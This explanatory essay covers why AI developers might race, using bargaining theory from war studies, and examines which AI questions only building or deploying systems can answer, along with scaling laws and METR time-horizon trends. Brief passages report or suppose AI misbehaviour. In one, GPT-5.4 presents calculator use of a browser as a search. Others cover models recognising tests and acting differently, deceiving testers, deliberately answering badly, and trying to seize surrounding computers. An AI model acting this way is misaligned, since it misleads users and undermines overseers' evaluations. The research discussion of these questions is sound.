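# Uncertainties about AI trajectories that only building and deploying systems can resolve

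## Why rivals might race instead of agreeing

The trajectory of artificial intelligence (AI) is how its abilities, pace of improvement and effects change over time. Researchers can settle some questions about it in advance through forecasting, calculation or tests on small systems, but others may remain unanswered until someone builds the systems and puts them to use. One such question is how much more capable a system becomes when its developer uses more computing power, more data or a larger model (returns to scale). Another is how quickly progress accelerates once AI does much of the research that improves AI (takeoff speed).

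Companies and governments have to decide how fast to build AI before they know how it will develop, all while watching each other. Political scientists have long studied a similar situation in war, where two sides fight when they could have settled, often without knowing how the fight will go. Their work supplies much of the vocabulary for thinking about an AI race.

### What developers do, and what racing means

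Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies or state programmes building the most capable AI systems of their time. A new model goes through roughly four overlapping stages. In training, the developer uses large computing clusters to process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's internal settings until it performs well. In testing, staff and sometimes outside evaluators measure what the model can do and look for dangerous behaviour. In internal deployment, the developer's own employees use the model, often to write code and run experiments for its successor. In release, the developer makes the model available to customers, though it may choose to keep a model for internal use only.

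Outsiders can examine a released model but see much less of the earlier stages. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a rival can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but will struggle to tell which algorithms it runs, and that this gets harder as developers keep their best models internal for longer.

Racing here means building faster, or with less caution, because a rival is building, so hurrying only because customers are impatient doesn't count. A company that drops two weeks of safety tests because a competitor is about to launch is racing, even if its training run goes no faster than planned.

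AI developers themselves described something like this race in 2026. Employees of the leading companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They conceded that no company was in a position to slow down alone. Six weeks later, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He committed Anthropic unilaterally to the first step, which gives outside evaluators the same access as employees. The second step needs coordination across the industry, and the third needs coordination between governments.

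Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any of these companies could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump all stood in the way. The rivals said they would prefer a slower contest but had trouble arranging one, much as states sometimes go to war even though both sides would prefer a settlement.

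### The puzzle of costly conflict

War destroys things, so the two sides have less to share afterwards than they did before. Both could have done better by agreeing on the final division at the start, without fighting. Fearon's central question in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is what stops two rational sides from reaching such an agreement.

In his example, two parties can split $100 by agreement, or either can force a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking everything. A fight is then worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each party. Neither should accept less than that in a deal, but any split that gives each between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

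In the general case, side A wins a war with probability *p*, and fighting causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, measured as fractions of the prize. A therefore expects *p − a* from war, and B expects *1 − p − b*. If both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the average outcome, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p − a* and *p + b*. This set of mutually preferred settlements is called the bargaining range. Its width is *a + b*, so the losses from fighting create the room for a deal. Risk aversion widens the range further, since a settlement also spares both sides a gamble.

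It follows that a war needs more explaining than "both sides thought they would gain from it". They may well have thought so, and a settlement would still have paid them more. Fearon identified three explanations that hold up logically:

- A side may have private information about its strength or resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it in order to get better terms.
- The sides may be unable to commit themselves to a deal, because one of them would later gain by breaking it.
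- The stakes may be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can occupy.

Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because rivals can usually add side payments, link the dispute to other issues or take turns. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots for it, which would be less destructive than a war, but the loser might fight anyway.

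Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) in effect gives the commitment explanation for why AI companies race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Rivals can face this dilemma even if neither is ignorant of anything.

American companies also face an obstacle that Fearon's theory leaves out, which is that courts may punish them for making a bargain. Fearon was writing about states, which have no court above them to enforce one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) covered an antitrust suit that accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Amodei had acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government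 support.

### Three kinds of not knowing

The "uncertainty" that people often blame for races and wars can mean several different things. *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (2017), a review of the research, uses the word as a synonym for asymmetric information, where one side knows something the other does not. That usage is too narrow for AI, because some facts about the technology may be unknown to everyone.

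Uncertainty is shared when no party knows a fact and all have the same evidence about it. Two developers share uncertainty about takeoff speed, for example, if they have read the same research and neither has secret results.

Private information is a fact that one party knows and its rival does not. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a 50% chance if it attacked at once. These estimates added up to far more than 100%, and much of the disagreement came from facts that only the Japanese knew. They had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and understood how much their own army had improved. Telling the Russians this would have done little good, because a weak Japan would have made the same claims.

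Differing priors are differences in starting beliefs that don't come from different evidence. For example, two experts might read the same papers, and one expects a fast takeoff while the other expects a slow one. Fearon excluded such cases from his strictly rational explanations, following the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational people with identical information should reach identical estimates. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam instead built a model of war around conflicting priors. It is one of several costly-process models, in which the sides can keep bargaining and learning while they fight. Fey and Ramsay (2005) defended the usual assumption of common priors against Smith and Stam. Harsanyi's standard looks demanding for a technology with so little track record. Fearon allowed that analysts facing a complex world might reason from the same facts to different conclusions, but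 he called that bounded rationality.

Real disputes about AI mix all of these. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. It is hard to tell from outside whether a reader who doubts him lacks evidence that Anthropic holds or has the same evidence and weighs it differently.

### An example with numbers

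Suppose two developers, a leader and a laggard, are competing for 100 points of gains from advanced AI. If takeoff is fast, the leader's head start compounds and it ends up with 90 points, leaving 10 for the laggard. If takeoff is slow, the laggard partly catches up and the leader gets 60. Each side also loses 10 points by racing, for example through duplicated work or accidents that more testing would have prevented.

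Suppose both sides agree that the chance of a fast takeoff is 50%. If they race, the leader gets an average of 75 of the 100 points and the laggard gets 25, but racing loses each side 10 points, which leaves them with 65 and 15. The laggard would therefore let the leader have up to 85 points to avoid a race. Any agreement that gives the leader between 65 and 85 points is better for both sides than racing.

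Changing the odds moves this range up or down but does not shrink it, so long as both sides hold the same belief:

| Leader's estimate of a fast takeoff | Laggard's estimate | Least the leader accepts | Most the laggard concedes | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65 | 85 | 20 points |
| 90% | 90% | 77 | 97 | 20 points |
| 10% | 10% | 53 | 73 | 20 points |
| 90% | 10% | 77 | 73 | none |

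Shared uncertainty does not by itself prevent risk-neutral rivals from reaching an agreement. Even if neither side knows whether AI takeoff will be fast, they can bargain over the average of the possible outcomes. One side will probably regret the terms later, but that doesn't prevent them from agreeing now.

Work on war suggests the same. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) noted in *The Armed Peace* that almost every international crisis involves uncertainty but few crises become wars. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) modelled a state in *Learning When to Fight* that can use resources to learn its own military strength in secret before it receives an offer. If learning takes too many resources, the state stays as ignorant as its rival, and there is no war in the model. War becomes possible once learning takes few enough resources for the state to do it while its rival remains ignorant.

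Uncertainty alone, then, is not enough to produce a race. The table's last row adds differing priors. The leader is 90% sure of a fast takeoff, so it expects an average of 87 points from a race, or 77 after costs, and demands at least 77 in any agreement. The laggard thinks a fast takeoff is only 10% likely. It expects a race to give the leader an average of 63 points and itself 37, or 27 after costs, so it will concede at most 73. The leader's minimum is four points more than the laggard will concede, so no fixed split satisfies both.

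Only quite a large disagreement would rule out a deal. Each percentage point of difference between the two estimates removes 0.3 points from a range that starts out 20 points wide, so the estimates have to differ by more than about 67 percentage points before the range closes. A deal is more fragile when the racers have less to lose. If racing took only 3 points from each side, a gap of just over 20 percentage points would be enough to close the range. The racers' own losses might well be small if the public bears most of the harm from an accident. Fearon deliberately set aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. That exclusion may be a significant omission for AI, since only losses that fall on the bargainers themselves give them a reason to settle.

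Private information can start a race even when both sides begin with the same priors. Suppose both initially put the chance of a fast takeoff at 50%, but the leader has since run experiments on its internal models and now knows whether takeoff will be fast or slow. The laggard doesn't know, and it can make one final offer. The leader will accept 50 points if it knows takeoff will be slow, but if it knows takeoff will be fast, it expects 80 points from racing, after costs, and will refuse anything less.

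The laggard could offer 80, which either kind of leader accepts, and keep 20 for certain. If it offers 50 instead, there is an even chance that takeoff is slow, in which case the leader accepts and the laggard keeps 50. Otherwise the leader refuses and races, and the laggard is left with nothing after its costs. The lower offer gives the laggard 25 on average, so it makes that offer and accepts an even chance of a race that both sides would have given something up to avoid. Powell calls this the risk-return trade-off. The laggard can't resolve the uncertainty by asking what the experiments showed, because a leader that had found takeoff to be slow could gain 30 points by saying it was fast.

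In both cases, it might seem that the rivals could avoid a race by agreeing to divide the gains according to how takeoff turns out, with the leader getting 90 points if it is fast and 60 if it is slow. Each side would get what the race would have given it and save 10 points, so both should prefer this contract to racing, whatever they believe or secretly know.

An agreement to share the gains from AI would be hard to enforce. After a fast takeoff, the leader would have to hand over the laggard's share just when it had least to fear from refusing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise, by the United States, never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest warn that penalties that look heavy today might look trivial to a country whose power AI had multiplied. They are more hopeful where the adversary is itself unsure what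 AI will make possible, because modest reassurance may then be enough to keep it from attacking.

The contract also needs someone to establish, without a race, how fast takeoff is. If a small test could do that, the rivals could run it and divide the gains according to the result. But if they can learn this only by building the systems, they would have to agree on who builds them, and how fast, before knowing the answer.

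## When a question can be answered only by running the experiment

Takeoff speed may be a question that can be answered only by running the experiment, which means either building a system at the scale in question or deploying one at that scale. For a given method and date, a question needs the experiment if no evidence available without it would shift a well-informed forecaster's probability enough to change a decision.

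The fact that only building a system would answer a question isn't by itself a reason to build it. Suppose a company will train a very large model only if the chance that the model would deceive its testers is below 5%. A forecaster who has read all the existing research puts the chance at 20%. Tests on smaller models could move that estimate to 12% or 30%, but not below 5%, so only training the large model would answer the question. The company still shouldn't train it, because 20% is above its limit.

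People can also sometimes do without the answer. In the earlier example of the leader and the laggard, a deal that gives the leader 75 of the 100 points is better for both sides than racing, as long as they agree on a probability of fast takeoff between about 17% and 83%. If a small test moved them both from 50% to 70%, they would both still prefer the deal. They need to know the actual speed only if the payouts in their contract depend on it.

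### Why the method and the date matter

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg described questions of fact that scientists can state but can't answer. One was whether a small dose of radiation, close to what regulators then allowed people to receive each year, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Answering that directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 8 billion mice. Another was how often a nuclear reactor suffers a catastrophic accident. If the rate is one in 10 million per reactor per year, engineers would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to expect one accident.

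A letter replying to Weinberg, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that his examples mixed questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. The distinction matters for AI because better theory or a cheaper test can remove the need for an experiment.

Developers' usual tests are a poor guide to how often a new chatbot will misbehave with ordinary users, because they rely heavily on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an alternative. Researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove its last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. Automated graders then count the faults.

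In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether simulated deployment could forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For one model, GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, though they had adjusted the method after the model's release. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In the 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed substantially, the method predicted the direction of the change 12 times, compared with 7 times for forecasts based on provocative prompts.

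The forecasts also had serious failures. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. On average, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model.

A developer can now learn something before release that it used to learn mostly afterwards. But it still has to build the model first, and it needs conversations from earlier releases, so somebody has already run much the same experiment on the public with an older model.

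### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes two ways of learning about a new technology. Learning by doing produces information only as people build or use the technology at a larger scale, while learning by waiting produces it as time passes at a fixed scale. Learning by doing is risky because a developer may be unable to undo a dangerous expansion, but waiting delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this distinction to argue for a speed limit on scaling up.

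One model represents information on a grid, with the level of the technology, *l*, on one axis and time, *t*, on the other. Each point has a body of information, *F(l, t)*, which contains everything known at any point no higher in level and no later in time. Some points can't be ranked. For example, a company that has run a powerful model for a month and one that has run a weak model for three years each know things the other doesn't.

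Pooling what the two companies know may not be enough either. Some side effects appear only after a technology has been used widely for a long time. Suppose companies give AI the work that junior programmers used to do. A five-year trial at one company wouldn't show whether the whole industry will run short of senior programmers, since that company could hire from others. A month of use across the industry wouldn't show it either, because juniors take years to become senior. Any shortage would appear only after most companies had stopped training juniors for several years.

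Mathematical models of this type often assume that the two sources of information are independent, so that waiting at one level reveals nothing new about what people would find at a higher level. Koh and Sanguanmoo drop this assumption because a later discovery can change the meaning of an earlier observation at a lower level. For instance, a developer might dismiss a small model's odd test answers as noise, then learn a year later that the model had been answering badly on purpose. The developer could then learn something about larger models from the old results. Because waiting can reveal some of what building would reveal, the definition needs a date.

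### Five classes of question

The table sorts questions by the cheapest evidence that would settle them.

| What settles the question | Example | How |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | How much computing a planned training run will use | Work it out from the size of the model and the amount of data |
| Extrapolating a trend | How far a model's prediction error will fall with ten times the computing power | Extend a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models |
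| A small-scale test | Which of two mixes of training data suits a small change to a model | Train a small model on each and compare them |
| Building at full scale | Whether a model more capable than any before it will deceive its testers | Train the model and study it before release |
| Use by many people | Whether an industry that gives junior work to AI runs short of senior staff | Watch what happens over several years |

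We can misjudge whether a question can be answered only by running the experiment. A trend used to forecast returns to scale may break, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

Weinberg noted that engineers usually build a full-scale prototype of something as small as a jet engine but cannot do so for a huge dam. Training a frontier model may be as big a commitment as building a dam, but once the model exists, its developer can examine it before anybody relies on it, as engineers do with a jet engine. It is therefore useful to separate questions that require a full-scale model from those that also require many users.

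In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society, because people can't anticipate all of its effects, however carefully they try. He builds on David Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it may be so entrenched that it is very hard to change.

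*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He favoured oversight that adapts as evidence comes in. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) considers another solution, which is to predict the futures a technology might bring before the technology exists. If that worked well, some questions in the table's last row would move to a higher row.

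### What makes cheap evidence fail

Thresholds are one reason a trend or a small test may mislead. Weinberg's figure of 0.5% depends on the effect of radiation being proportional to the dose, but some indirect evidence suggested that it rises with the square of the dose. If so, the small dose would raise the mutation rate by only 0.0025%, 200 times less. Both curves pass through the same point at high doses, so a measurement there can't show which is right. AI researchers have the same problem in the other direction when they measure small models and want to know about large ones. An ability absent from every small model might appear suddenly in a bigger one, or might never appear.

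Feedback magnifies small errors in an estimate. Suppose AI helps to build better AI, and each round of improvement is 1.1 times as large as the one before. After twenty rounds, the improvements are almost seven times their original size. If the ratio is 0.9 instead, they shrink to about an eighth. A small experiment that puts the ratio at 1.0, give or take 0.1, therefore leaves open whether progress will accelerate or die out.

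People ask a more capable model for different things, and attackers look for requests that its developer didn't test. This adaptation mattered less than one might expect for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues found that their largest forecasting errors came mainly from an imperfect copy of the model's tools and surroundings. Without that problem, their worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. But they compared successive models in one series, used for much the same things, so their result is weaker evidence about a model that lets people do something new.

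Testing can miss rare faults even if nobody adapts. If a developer runs a million test conversations and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. Over a billion real conversations, that would still allow about 3,000 failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to address this by estimating how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, including questions that haven't produced one yet. The highest risk among the questions in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, and the method extends that trend to the number of questions expected after release. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) successfully used a related approach to model the risk from unseen questions. However, that test split a single set of questions at random, so the unseen questions were of the same kind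 as the others, which may not be true of the questions real users ask.

An AI system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that this can distort results in either direction. A model might behave well because someone is checking, or badly because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment (whether its behaviour fits what people intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

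It is not clear how much a model's awareness of being tested changes what it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which altering this awareness changed a model's behaviour, and others in which it had little or no effect. More realistic tests also help, at least in ordinary conversations, because a model that can't tell them from real use has no cue to act on. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations, it marked 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests.

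### Irreducibility, chaos and ignorance

In the theory of computation, a process is computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its outcome, so anyone who wants to know its millionth step must in effect go through all the steps before it. An idealised planet's orbit is reducible because a formula gives the planet's position at any date. Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that many common systems have no such formula.

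Part of his argument concerns universal systems, which can imitate any other computing system. If a machine could always predict a universal system faster than that system runs, the universal system could imitate the machine, and the machine would have to run faster than itself, which is impossible. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, made the idea more precise. Their definition also covers predictors that follow almost the same steps as the original process, and they proved that no computation can reach the result of an irreducible process faster than simulating it.

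Even if an AI system is irreducible, people may not need to build it to make decisions about it, because most decisions don't depend on every detail of its behaviour. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied 256 simple programs, each of which repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells according to a fixed rule. One program, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. But if an observer groups its cells in threes and counts a group as black only when all three cells are black, the groups follow a much simpler rule, which makes their future easy to predict.

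Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplified versions of 240 of the 256 programs. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, and for the one program in the set that they knew to be irreducible, the predictable version was trivial. Still, they showed that a process can be irreducible in detail even when its broad behavior is predictable. For AI, this means a forecaster might be unable to predict a model's exact words but still predict how often it will refuse a request.

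A question can also require an experiment when no irreducible process is involved. In Weinberg's mouse example, the difficulty was the number of animals. And anyone who knows an irreducible program's rule can run it on an ordinary computer, without a factory or a million users.

In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until they dominate the outcome. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the molecules in an office, whose paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, though nobody has to track them to know the air pressure. Chaos can make even a full-scale experiment uninformative. If chance details of training determined whether a model turned out deceptive, a developer would learn little about the next model from building one, and would have to build several.

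Ignorance is easier to fix when someone has already run the experiment. A minister who hasn't read a published safety test can read it. A developer trailing a rival that has run the experiment needs the rival's results and some reason to believe them.

### A sealed simulation

The definition does not settle whether testing an AI in a simulation avoids the experiment or runs it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an advanced AI would try to take control of the computers around it, and puts the AI in a simulated world cut off from every outside network. If the simulation is accurate enough to answer the question, the AI in it must be about as capable as the real one, so the developer has already built the system it was trying to learn about.

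"Scale" can mean how capable a system is or how much of the world it can affect, and the answer depends on separating the two. Koh and Sanguanmoo combine development and deployment in a single level, which suits their purpose but hides this difference. The sealed simulation runs the AI at full capability but, if the seal holds, gives it almost no ability to affect the world. The developer can avoid releasing the AI but still has to build it. For the purposes of a race, answering the question still requires the experiment, because whoever runs the simulation then has the AI.

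OpenAI did something similar on a small scale before it gave employees coding agents based on GPT-5.5. Researchers took 120,000 records of employees' sessions with an earlier model and had GPT-5.5 itself continue the work, while another AI model simulated the tools. When they gave that second model extra material, such as the code as it had stood at the time, a program that tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones did hardly better than guessing.

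A cheaper stand-in would have to be less capable than the real system but still act like it in the respect that matters. Wolfram's argument rules out a general method for predicting everything faster than by running the experiment, but a stand-in could still answer one rough question. It is hard to show that the stand-in is good enough without comparing it to the real system.

### When a builder says that only building will tell

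AI developers have an interest in saying that the world can learn what it needs to know only if they build AI systems. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that many of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human level, and that researchers would struggle to make progress on them without such systems. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for iterative deployment, which means releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them.

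The two arguments rest on nearly opposite premises. Anthropic stressed that large models differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways, while OpenAI's case depends on progress being continuous, so that lessons from the current model carry over to the next. Both could be right about different questions. But if progress is smooth enough for those lessons to carry over, researchers should also be able to learn a good deal about the next model from existing ones before building it. If progress is sudden, careful experience with the current model may not prepare them well for the next one.

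An opinion piece in The Hill objected that nobody would accept iterative deployment from a drug company, which has to show that a product is safe and effective before selling it for general use. Drug companies test their products on people in controlled trials first, so the comparison is a stronger objection to testing AI on the general public than to building a system and studying it in a secure setting.

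The claim that a question can be answered only by building the system becomes testable if the builder has to say what forecast would have been enough and why nobody can get it. The company with the 5% limit, for example, would state that limit, its current estimate of 20%, and the evidence that would bring the estimate down to the limit. It would then explain why smaller models can't provide that evidence, perhaps because the trend changes at some threshold or because the models can detect the tests. Critics can check these reasons, and they can refute the claim by producing a test that works without building the system.

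Researchers have already somewhat weakened Anthropic's claim in this way. They train models, called model organisms, to have hidden faults and study them much as biologists study fruit flies. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, such models have helped researchers study deceptive behaviour that survives safety training. So researchers can learn that safety training can miss deception without waiting for near-human-level AI. But a planted fault doesn't show whether deception would arise by itself in a more capable model, and Anthropic's claim is harder to dismiss on that question.

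The developer should also have to justify its deadline. Almost any question can be made to require the experiment by insisting on an answer next month. If another year of work on existing models would probably settle the question, the developer should have to explain why it can't wait. It may truthfully reply that a rival won't wait either. An agreement with the rival could remove that obstacle, but it couldn't change how much can be learned about a large model by studying a small one.

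## How far returns to scale extend

Developers can use models trained with a tiny fraction of the computing power to forecast a large model's average error on text. They are worse at forecasting what the large model will be able to do, and they can't tell from existing models where the gains from scale will stop.

### Forecasting a model's error

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a 12% chance would have a loss of about 2.1.

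In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a scaling law to their losses:

*L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b*

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. *A* and *a* determine how much the model's limited size adds to the loss and how fast that addition shrinks as the model grows. *B* and *b* do the same for data. To fit the law, a developer trains many small models, records *N*, *D* and *L* for each, and has a computer search for the values of the five constants that best match the recorded losses.

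Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *a* = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and *b* = 0.28. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, the size term is 0.16 and the data term is 0.28, so the predicted loss is 2.13. For a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, the two terms shrink to 0.07 and 0.15, and the predicted loss is 1.91.

Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to *N* times *D*, so the second run uses about 100 times as much as the first. This halves the avoidable part of the loss, meaning everything above *E*, from 0.44 to 0.22. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again. Under the formula, returns keep diminishing but never stop.

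OpenAI tested this kind of forecast with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), engineers accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. They made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any of its partial results.

### From error to abilities

A loss of 1.91 doesn't show whether a model can fix a bug for a customer or will try to deceive a tester. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones abruptly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

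Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If a sum has a five-digit answer and earns a point only when all five digits are right, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. The score jumps even though the underlying skill improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump mostly became a smooth climb.

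"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" is probably right that many apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. But this helps forecasters less than it might seem. Someone who needs the correct sum can't use an answer with only four of its five digits right, so for that person the ability does appear suddenly. To see it coming, a forecaster has to know in advance which smoother quantity to track. For addition, the forecaster can count correct digits, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for deceiving a tester.

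Researchers have since tried to predict task scores by first predicting loss from model size and data, then predicting the score from the loss. Bhagia and colleagues did this in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), using small models that took 1% of the computing power of the two large models. On four multiple-choice tests, their predictions were within two percentage points of the large models' actual scores. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data on such forecasts and found that task scores closely followed a simple trend only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely change the trend.

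The GPT-4 report gives an example of a trend that reversed. One test checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

### METR's time-horizon trend

Scaling laws compare models trained in similar ways. Developers change their methods over several years, so forecasters often plot models' abilities against their release dates instead. The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

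METR's researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

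*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. It estimated a horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but only 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The old tasks had given 109 days for models since 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up came from changing the test.

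The tests then began to run out of hard tasks. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR updated its tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

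Forecasts made from this trend depend heavily on which years the forecaster includes. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave 24 hours as her median forecast for the end of the year and put the chance of more than 40 hours at 20%. Opus 4.6 reached half her median within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she worked out what she would have predicted by extending different stretches of the trend from a starting point of five hours:

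| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| From 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

If a working week is 40 hours, the trend since 2024 has given the most accurate forecast so far, though METR changed its tasks in the meantime. Cotra's January forecast was too low, and her revised forecast of over 100 hours by the end of the year now looks too high.

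The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. None of the variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. In March 2026, METR suggested that noise in the task lengths might be inflating the leading models' horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any cut from 0% to 60%.

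Equal multiples of task length may also not be equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have exaggerated the trend at the time, but this can't explain why horizons kept growing so quickly afterwards.

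The trend also does not carry over to other kinds of work. In January 2026, METR noted that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam acknowledges the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. Even so, a forecaster who correctly predicts next year's horizon may be badly wrong about what the model can do in an office.

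### Breaks in the trend

Whether AI progress appears to have sped up depends partly on which curve is fitted to the data. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares curves on four measures: an index that combines many tests, METR's time horizon (as a logarithm), an index of mathematical ability, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems. The researchers tried eight curves on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the early models, checked how well it predicted the results of models from the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

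Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines predicted it best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted progress best, perhaps because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers hadn't trained for.

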